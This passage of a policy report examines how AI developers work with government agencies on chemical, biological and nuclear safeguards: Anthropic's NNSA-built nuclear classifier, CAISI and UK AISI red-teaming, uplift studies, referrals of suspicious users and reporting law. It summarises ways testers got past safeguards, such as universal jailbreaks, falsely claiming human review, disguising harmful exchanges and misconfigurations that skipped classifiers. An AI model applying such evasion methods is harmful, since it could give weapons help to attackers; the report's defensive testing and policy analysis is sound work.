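| 0.0001% | Assumed | 100 | about 1 |

If concerning conversations were ten times as common as assumed, the figures in the last column would be a tenth as large, but still high in the first two rows.

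A developer would have to test 30,000 benign artificial prompts without a false alarm to show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent. Estimating the rate from live traffic is much easier. Nearly all of that traffic is benign, so the share of conversations the classifier flags is almost the same as its false-alarm rate. Anthropic could therefore estimate the rate from its own logs and publish it without revealing anything about weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real conversations but does not give a false-alarm rate.

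### The classifier on live traffic

Anthropic first deployed the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. It soon flagged harmless conversations, because events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news and people were asking Claude about them. Anthropic found that a second automatic step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events.

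A second step can greatly reduce the work for human reviewers. If it removed 99 percent of false alarms and lost 10 percent of real catches, both assumed figures, about 3,800 false alarms and 85 real cases would remain at the false-alarm rate of 0.38 percent. At five minutes per conversation, reading them would take about 325 hours, compared with more than 31,000 hours for everything the classifier had flagged. The saving depends on the second step using different information from the first. The summaries helped with the Middle East conversations because they supplied context that a single exchange lacked. A second classifier trained on the same prompts might have repeated the mistake.

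Even then, about 98 percent of the remaining conversations would be harmless. A person with some knowledge of nuclear science needs to review each conversation before the company closes an account or tells anyone outside the company. The reviewer also needs a way to consult the NNSA about hard cases, because the indicators come without the secret reasons behind them.

The prompts that Anthropic describes its classifier flagging in actual use came from its own red-teamers, who were deliberately testing Claude with concerning prompts and did not know about the classifier. This was a useful blind test of the whole system in practice, but it shows less about how well the classifier would detect a real attacker, who would try to sound harmless.

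Someone who has to ask many questions may still escape detection by a classifier with a miss rate of 5.2 percent, because its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the indicators don't cover a particular way of putting the questions, a person who uses it may escape every time. If the mistakes were independent, a person who held three concerning conversations would escape detection in all three only about once in 7,000 attempts.

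### Whether other developers adopted the method

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. There is no public sign that another developer has done so.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops warned that it was hard to make progress on weapons without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The workshops therefore concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The update mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models.

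Members may have adopted the method without announcing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group releases material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it for information hazards. But "easily" is probably too optimistic, because a company that copies the five steps from a blog post still needs permission to use the indicators and someone at the NNSA to check the labels. It also has to validate the result on its own traffic, since its customers may ask different questions from Anthropic's.

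The classifier does not solve another problem raised at the workshops. The Frontier Model Forum argues that harmful knowledge about nuclear facilities is difficult to separate from knowledge about other critical infrastructure. A person planning a theft might ask about building layouts, staff or transport without mentioning anything nuclear, and indicators of weapons development could miss these questions. Because attackers' main obstacle is getting nuclear material, the Forum suggests that stress-testing the security of the facilities may be more useful than testing models. That seems right for theft and sabotage, though operators of nuclear sites would have to do most of the work. A developer can still reduce the risk from weapons design at modest cost.

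OpenAI tested its o1 model on nuclear and radiological weapons without such a partner, and used no classified information or Restricted Data. It acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

OpenAI has since had plenty of contact with the department's laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it previously worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing o1's reasoning. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, to speed up national security research. Using the models for research shows how useful they are to physicists. To learn whether they would help an outsider build a weapon,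 the laboratory would have to ask different questions and score the answers. Having the models on a classified machine makes such a test easier to arrange, but it is not evidence that one took place.

### Attacking biological safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI under voluntary agreements. Much of the work involved searching for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different dangerous questions. An attacker who finds one can therefore reuse it.

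OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how UK AISI began to attack the company's biological safeguards in May of that year. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser and run code, and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers much more than an ordinary user gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, from which it had removed certain guardrails
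- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the ability to switch off individual defences and the system that bans accounts

Each form of access saves testers time or helps them learn something different. Testers can read the monitors' reasoning to see why a dangerous request got through. They can switch off one defence to find out whether the next would have stopped the same attack. A model without guardrails gives them the full answer to a dangerous question, so they can judge whether the information that gets past the safeguards is useful.

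The teams met about once a week until August. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard and UK AISI would attack it again. OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It fixed some of the problems by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its rules and some by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI also found serious configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, because the material never reached the classifiers.

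According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch an attacker who was still developing such a method. This is plausible for someone working from a single account, but less convincing for a patient group that spreads its attempts over many accounts or practises on a different model. OpenAI's description gives no success rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement.

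US CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could defeat an early version by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because a narrow fix would have left related attacks open. The testers later built an automatic system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked well.

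Anthropic gave the testers a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected, and let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. The teams were in daily contact during the busiest periods. The company concluded that deep access and repeated testing reveal complex weaknesses that a single evaluation would miss. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, although neither company's account mentions this.

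The NNSA told Anthropic which conversations were concerning, but in these tests the companies decided what counted as misuse. OpenAI's own policies defined biological misuse in its work with UK AISI, and Anthropic gave its testers a list of prohibited requests. Testers who get a prohibited answer have shown that the filter leaks, but not that the company prohibited the right things. Anthropic says that the institutes went beyond attacking the filter and questioned the evidence behind its assumptions about attackers. Hired virologists can help a company write a reasonable list for biology, but a list for chemical weapons is harder to write without a defence laboratory. Neither company describes results specific to chemistry.

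CAISI has also tested what OpenAI's models know about chemistry and biology. OpenAI says this work had been going on for more than a year by September 2025, but the only CAISI results it describes concern computer security. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The biological safeguards needed months of repeated work. Engineers can often fix a software flaw completely, but a classifier trained to recognise one way of disguising a harmful request may still miss others.

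### The Los Alamos laboratory study

OpenAI's project with Los Alamos was meant to measure whether a model helps people do practical work, which written tests cannot show. OpenAI (2024) announced it as the first experiment of its kind with models that can see and hear. Experts and novices would carry out a safe procedure of standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, with help from GPT-4o. A participant who did not recognise a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask. The researchers planned to measure how much the model improved task completion and accuracy.

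A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that the study had taken place. Following guidance from AI, non-experts engineered common laboratory bacteria to produce insulin and then purified it. The laboratory says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

This short summary contains no figures, not even the number of people who took part or succeeded. It also omits how the experts performed and whether a comparison group worked without AI. Without such a group, the study could show that novices can finish the task with a model's help, but not how much the model contributed. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which needed no secret information, is much stronger evidence. Its finding of no clear uplift does not necessarily conflict with the Los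 Alamos result, because the tasks, models and forms of help were different. But the statement that uplift is possible is of very little use to a developer setting a danger threshold.

The laboratory paid for the research from its own research and development funds, so it may have more detailed results that it has chosen not to release. It had good reason to be careful about describing exactly where the model helped most, but it could have published the number of participants and the completion rates for a harmless insulin experiment, as Hong and colleagues did for their tasks.

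### What system cards disclose about government tests

Anthropic's system cards have differed in how much they disclose about government tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has sections on radiological and nuclear risks, red-teaming with CAISI and tests by UK AISI. Anthropic's threshold at the time concerned help to a state's biological weapons programme. Anthropic wrote that it was harder than it would have liked to rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

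The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological tests but no heading for nuclear ones. Anthropic names several private organisations as partners in the chemical and biological work: Frontier Design Group ran a planning exercise; SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the virology tests; and Dyno Therapeutics contributed tasks in biological design. The account of the tests with human experts does not name a government agency.

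The model may have been tested for nuclear risks even though its card has no heading for them. Anthropic's scaling policy has no nuclear threshold, so its staff may have seen no need for a separate section, and in August 2025 the company said it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. Another possible explanation is political. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump had directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Readers of the card cannot tell whether the tests continued in secret, stopped or went unmentioned. Anthropic could clarify this in one sentence without revealing anything classified.

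OpenAI has been similarly brief about recent models. When OpenAI announced its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model's capabilities. The announcement was mainly about cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not mention nuclear, chemical or biological tests in that promise.

### How this kind of testing goes wrong

A developer or an agency can often recognise a weak test from the records it leaves:

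| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Late access | The test began after release, or the findings concern an older model |
| Shallow access | The logs are full of refusals, and testers cannot say what the model knows |
| Too few experts | Experts give the same model very different scores |
| Results that nobody can publish | The company confirms a test but gives no result, and its engineers cannot explain the safeguard |
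| A test with the same blind spots as the safeguard | Scores are excellent, but mistakes in live traffic come as a surprise |
| A test that misses real adversaries | The safeguard catches the company's own testers, while real cases resemble nothing in the test |

Late access is the easiest problem to prevent. Developers should give testers a new model as soon as a reasonably complete version exists, and the testers can repeat the most important questions on the final one. Tests of safeguards can start even earlier, as they did when Anthropic and OpenAI shared prototypes.

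Removing a model's safeguards does not always stop refusals. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 with human experts, and it still occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or performed poorly on them. The company did not think this changed its conclusions. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The same tests show how much can depend on one expert. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemists thought it was about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. The chemists may have asked about different things or had different skill in using the model, but with only three of them, an average would mean very little. Weapons laboratories could help by supplying more people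 qualified to judge.

Secrecy makes such disagreements harder to notice. If an agency reports only that a model "passed", the developer cannot know whether the experts all agreed. The agency should at least report the number of experts and the spread of their scores, and it can do so without revealing any questions or answers.

The hardest part of testing is finding out whether a test resembles a real attack. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by the companies that sell it. The scoring could reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so the results could have overstated or understated the risk.

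Government testers may also find weaknesses that few attackers could. UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and did not have to worry about losing its accounts, and OpenAI points out that a real attacker has neither advantage. But a state programme can spend years on the problem and may have better scientists than the testers. The jailbreaks UK AISI found therefore do not show how often criminals will succeed, and a determined state might succeed even if UK AISI had found no more.

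The NNSA could partly correct for this in the nuclear case. After Anthropic finished a version of the classifier, agency staff who had not helped to write the indicators could write new test prompts based on their knowledge of real smuggling cases and foreign programmes. If the prompts were too sensitive to share, the NNSA could run the classifier on its own computers and send back only the score and the general subjects the classifier missed. Anthropic would then have to generate its own examples on those subjects to fix the gaps.

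## Reporting suspicious users and hazardous findings, and receiving warnings

When a classifier flags a conversation, someone at the company has to read it and decide what to do about the user. In a few cases the company makes a referral, which is a report about a user or conversation to the police or a security agency. Developers also tell governments and each other about dangerous things their models can do, even when nobody has misused the models. Governments send some information back, but little of what they are publicly known to send concerns weapons of mass destruction.

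### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles users who may be planning violence:

1. Automatic systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search messages and account behaviour for signs of a violation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour.
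3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a breach of the rules or sends it for closer examination.
4. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
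6. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

These rules cover violence in general. For biology, OpenAI said in June 2025 that it might notify the police in especially serious cases, but it did not explain how it would identify those cases. Google's public rules on government requests let it pass on information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Google does not say that the danger must be imminent.

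Companies have told the authorities about some serious misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Over the next ten days it closed accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. Unlike a computer intrusion, a conversation about a toxin may leave no victims to warn and no technical traces for an agency to check. There seems to be no public case of a developer's referral stopping a chemical or biological attack.

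Closing an account also alerts the user. Someone trying to make a weapon might then destroy evidence or move to an unmonitored model. In a serious case, the company should therefore ask the agency whether to delay the closure, and make sure the model gives no dangerous help in the meantime. If the agency doesn't answer within a day or so, the company should close the account.

The company should keep the records of any case it refers, because routine deletion could destroy evidence. It should also give the police the name of an employee they can reach at night. Investigators often cannot tell the company how a case ended, but they could at least say whether the report was useful. Without that feedback, the company's reviewers cannot learn whether they are referring too many people or too few.

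### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police after chats over several days that described gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*.

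OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", and that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary said the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

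That assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone involved in the letter already knew what the user had gone on to do. Judging the criterion requires knowing how many other accounts OpenAI would also report to the police under it, and how many of those users were dangerous. OpenAI did not give those numbers in the letter.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the killings. This is possible but hard to prove. Officers had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have made them take the danger more seriously, or they might have just added it to their existing file.

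Besides the problem with the threshold, the ban had not worked, because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. OpenAI later promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the company approached the force after the attack. But British Columbia officials who met the company the next day did not hear about the flagged chats, according to Particle.news.

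In March Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to several further steps. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reports that Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing would help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users. Solomon also asked OpenAI to apply the changes retroactively. A developer that lowers its threshold for CBRN cases should likewise apply the new threshold to old cases, because a weapons project that began a year ago may still be under way.

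### A threshold for weapons that take months to make

Imminence is a poor test for when to report a suspected biological weapons plot, because someone might spend a year learning techniques and obtaining equipment before choosing a target. The police have the best chance of stopping them during that year. The test is reasonable for a shooting, which one person can plan and carry out within days.

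In simplified form, a referral is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that the user is working towards an attack, r is the chance that a referral would stop it, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the cost of the referral, mainly the harm to a user who turns out to be innocent and the time of the police.

If a company would report a possible shooter who might kill ten people when p is one in 20, the same reasoning would justify a report at one in 20,000 for a weapon that might kill 10,000, provided r and C did not change. But no reviewer can distinguish a chance of one in 20,000 from one in two million, and no police force could investigate 20,000 people for each real plot. Each additional report would do more harm as investigators became overloaded, and they would probably begin to ignore the company.

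A sensible rule for CBRN weapons would not require a threat to be imminent, but would still require it to be credible. A reviewer would look for signs of harmful purpose or practical steps, such as an attempt to buy controlled material under a false name; questions about a pathogen would not be enough. Before any referral, a scientist should check whether the plan makes technical sense and whether an innocent project would explain it. The developer should still tell police about a person who clearly intends to kill but misunderstands the chemistry, because that person could choose a simpler weapon.

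### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. *From Prompt to Production*, a legal article published by the Colorado Bar Association, argues that the Act probably applies to companies like OpenAI. The main exception for referrals, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), allows a company to disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt, and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay".

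The exception permits a company to report but does not require it to. It is also looser than OpenAI's own rule, which uses the word "imminent". The U.S. Code once required a reasonable belief in an "immediate danger", but in 2002 Congress removed the requirements that the belief be reasonable and the danger immediate, so OpenAI chose the word "imminent" itself.

The words "without delay" still make the exception hard to use for a slow weapons project. If a user has spent four months asking about a pathogen, the company may have good reason to fear deaths but struggle to explain why its report couldn't wait for a warrant. But an agency that has never heard of the user won't apply for one. The company can't easily get around this by sending a summary, because the Act's definition of contents includes the substance and meaning of a message.

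Another exception in the U.S. Code covers messages that appear to concern a crime, but only if the company obtained them "inadvertently". A developer that runs a classifier to find such messages would have trouble meeting that condition. It might argue instead that it is the recipient of what users type to its chatbot, or that users agreed to disclosure by accepting the terms of service. A company should ask its lawyers about these arguments before it has an urgent case.

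The emergency exception also does not include foreign police forces such as the RCMP, because the Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body. A separate provision lets companies answer orders from governments that have a suitable agreement with the United States, such as Britain, but it does not cover warnings that a company volunteers about a foreign user.

The U.S. Code treats account records, such as a name or email address, differently. A company may give these to "any person other than a governmental entity", which apparently includes foreign police because "governmental entity" is defined narrowly. On that reading, American law would have let OpenAI give the RCMP the user's name in June 2025, but sharing the chats would have needed another legal basis. A company could also send chats to the FBI, which has liaison officers abroad, if it believed there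 was an emergency.

### Whom to tell

The best recipient depends on who can act:

| What the developer has found | Where to report it first |
|---|---|
| A user in the United States who seems about to attack | The local police and the FBI |
| A user in the United States who seems to be working towards a CBRN weapon | The weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office |
| A dangerous user in another country | That country's police, with the FBI's help if the law requires it |
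| Scientists who may work for a foreign weapons programme | The FBI, which can involve the intelligence agencies |
| A model that can give new help with a weapon | CAISI, or the NNSA for nuclear weapons |
| A weakness that other developers' safeguards may share | CAISI and the other developers |

Anthropic linked some of the biological misuse it disrupted to foreign states. Local police could have done little about a researcher in a government laboratory overseas. An intelligence agency could check the researcher's conversation with the AI model against what it knew about the laboratory, but it would be unlikely to tell the company what it found.

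### How DNA synthesis companies report orders

Companies that make DNA to order have had a similar arrangement for much longer. The US health department issued guidance for them in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A company compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer's institution knows about the order. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the company should hold the order and contact the nearest FBI weapons of mass destruction coordinator.

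Every FBI field office has at least one of these coordinators, an agent who gets to know the laboratories, universities and chemical businesses in the area before anything goes wrong. A worried employee can therefore call someone who knows what a pathogen sequence is and may already know the customer's laboratory.

AI developers could, and probably should, use the same coordinators, but their task is harder. A DNA company has the customer's name and delivery address, and it can refuse to ship a specific object. A chatbot company may have only an email address and a series of questions, some of which it may already have answered. It also handles far more conversations than a DNA company handles suspicious orders.

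The older system also works less well in practice than on paper. The guidance is voluntary, and little is public about how many reports the FBI receives or what happens to them. A good relationship with the FBI also doesn't help if a company fails to notice a suspicious order. In a test conducted with the FBI's knowledge, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers.

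### How Microsoft disclosed a weakness in DNA screening

A dangerous finding needs different treatment from a dangerous user, because there is nobody to investigate and the main task is to fix the weakness before others learn of it. In the best public example, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began a study in October 2023 that showed how AI protein-design tools could weaken the software that DNA companies use to check orders. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

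The researchers followed cybersecurity practice, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. They privately contacted DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations, and Microsoft alerted the US government. The software makers then spent months writing and testing improvements. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, about two years after the work began.

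The published article left out some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants must say who they are and why they want it, and the most sensitive material has stricter conditions. Other scientists can therefore check the work, which they could not have done if Microsoft had kept the material secret.

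The improved software still missed some of the designs, and companies that do not screen orders gained nothing from it. The process also depended on a fairly small group of companies that knew one another and could change their software. A developer that finds a weakness in its own safeguards can repair them even faster. But if it finds that a published open-weight model gives dangerous help, nobody can recall the copies, and early disclosure mainly gives health agencies and suppliers time to prepare.

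### Incident reports that the law requires

Most of the exchanges between developers and governments are voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have added some compulsory reports:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
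| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | An office in the state's financial services department | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California counts expert-level help with a CBRN weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. Developers must report harm that results from such a risk, theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a company can describe a dangerous capability without making the description public.

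The European rules also mainly cover harm that has already happened. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. A company that follows the code would report a model's role in a chemical attack, but would not necessarily report a user it stopped beforehand.

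A failed attempt to get help with a nerve agent would probably fall outside all of these duties, as would a test in which a model gave dangerous advice to the company's own staff. A weapons agency could learn most from these cases, because there is still time to prevent an attack. The early-warning system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is building may cover part of the gap, since it is meant to include jailbreaks as well as security breaches.

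State emergency officials and the European AI Office also lack the NNSA's knowledge of weapons. They would have to pass a CBRN report on quickly, and a company should not assume they will. The company should send the legally required form and separately call the agency that can act.

### Sharing among developers

Someone banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and all six have signed its voluntary information-sharing agreement. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's written testimony to Congress, calls the agreement the first of its kind for frontier AI. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members, so important warnings may have to reach them another way.

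Meserole wants Congress to strengthen the existing channels, including those with CAISI, rather than create entirely new ones. In the testimony, Meserole also asks for clear guidance on antitrust and export law, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency could become public. The worry about disclosure is reasonable, because a developer will write a less useful report if a journalist or competitor might obtain it.

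Members can share a new type of jailbreak without identifying anyone. It is harder to decide whether they should share the names of banned users. The provision of American law that covers disclosures to foreign police also appears to let one company give another a user's account details, though not the user's conversations. A shared list would help catch someone who divides dangerous questions among several chatbots. It could also shut an innocent virologist out of every leading model because one reviewer made a mistake, without a court ruling and perhaps without an explanation. If developers create such a list, they should limit it to serious cases that a second reviewer has confirmed, remove old entries and let people appeal.

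Meserole also recommends that the channels focus on information recipients can act on. This matters for the agencies too, because ten well-explained warnings a year would be more useful to a weapons laboratory than a daily feed of flagged prompts that nobody has time to read.

### What governments tell developers

The best recent example of a two-way exchange comes from cryptography. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The government asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The exchange stayed secret for months. In early December, the NSA published a warning and practical advice for companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced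 that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

The companies' reports evidently led to action, and may also lead to new rules for the companies. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a right to see significant findings first. The agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies against foreign spies. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

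A biology team that follows this dispute might conclude that it could lose the right to continue its research if it reports a dangerous finding. Agencies can reduce that fear by saying in advance what they may ask for after a report and how long a pause could last. They should not promise that reports will never have consequences, because a pause will sometimes be the right response.

The NSA's warnings to the companies are mainly about theft. Foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", according to the statement published in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). Theft has some bearing on CBRN weapons, because someone who stole a model could run it without the company's safeguards. But the statement does not mention groups trying to make such weapons.

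The CIA has set up a new unit to organise briefings for American companies on China's AI work. These briefings go further than warnings about spies. According to Political Wire, they appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving American companies foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to Anadolu Agency's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), the companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the Washington Post, which broke the story, could not establish which companies take part or how much they learn.

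No comparable channel for intelligence on CBRN threats is publicly known. The closest known example is the list of warning signs that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but these describe suspicious conversations, not who is currently seeking a weapon. The FBI has long told sellers of chemicals and laboratory equipment what suspicious purchases look like, and it could give developers similar guidance without revealing secrets. Others have proposed a joint fusion centre for such exchanges.

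The CIA briefings show that the practical obstacles are manageable. If the CIA can find cleared employees, a secure room and a legal basis for sharing secrets about Chinese AI, it can probably do the same for a short quarterly briefing on terrorist groups and weapons programmes. The briefing should cover what such groups are trying to obtain, where they get stuck and whether they use chatbots. The agencies should also report when they have seen no change, since a developer that hears nothing cannot know whether the threat has changed.

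### Privacy and civil liberties

A referral can send armed police to the home of someone who has only typed words into a computer. OpenAI has warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). The company had an obvious interest in defending its decision about Tumbler Ridge, but the concern is real, because students, novelists and vaccine researchers all ask questions that look alarming out of context. Foreign scientists may fear losing their visas as well as their reputations.

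Critics also object that voluntary reports let the police avoid the courts. When Congress was considering the broader emergency exception in 2002, a FindLaw column warned that it would allow more disclosures of sensitive messages without court oversight or notice to the customer. The U.S. Code requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures. This provides some oversight of the Justice Department, including the FBI, but not of state or local police.

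The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Whether it covers conversations with chatbots "remains an open question", according to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 panel. The panellists thought that it should, and that the police should generally need a warrant. Their view has some support from a Supreme Court case in which the police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court held that the records did not lose protection just because a phone company kept them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. The Court's later *Chatrie* decision also gives their view some support but did not decide the question for chat logs, according to Best Lawyers.

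The Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict a company that searches its own systems and decides to report what it finds. This could change if an agency directs the search. If the FBI gave a developer a list of suspicious phrases and asked for everyone who used them, a court might treat the developer as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. Agencies should therefore provide warning signs to help developers protect their models, and let the developers decide whom to report.

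OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that its contract with the Pentagon rules out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance. This restriction limits what the government does with OpenAI's models but leaves open how much OpenAI may tell the government about its users, which matters more for referrals.

Canadian regulators and politicians are pressing OpenAI on both disclosure and privacy. British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company had refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press,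 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

Canada's proposed digital safety law, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to have crisis procedures for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) acknowledges that the bill affects freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University wants companies to publish plans for reducing risks and an independent regulator to enforce the rules. A regulator could inspect a sample of the cases a company did not refer, which nobody outside the company can do now.

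Companies could adopt some limits without a new law. A company can send only the messages that explain its concern and withhold the rest of the person's history unless a court orders its disclosure. It can require two people to approve each referral. It can also publish the number of referrals each year by country and type of danger, which would reveal nothing about weapons. O'Leary promised in the letter to work with Canada on transparency about reports to the police, and these figures would be a good place to start.

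The agency that receives a referral also needs rules. If it finds no threat, it should delete the report after a fixed period and not use it for unrelated purposes such as immigration enforcement. It should also tell the developer that the case is closed, so that an innocent researcher can get their account back.

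## Keeping the relationship going, and how it has broken down

Agencies spend time testing companies' models and following up their referrals, and they are more likely to keep doing so if they get something useful in return. Biodefence agencies want to use the models because a system that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous can also help scientists design a vaccine. Developers began offering them access on a large scale in 2026. That year the US government also clashed with Anthropic twice. Neither dispute was about the company's CBRN testing, but both put that work at risk.

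### What biodefence agencies receive

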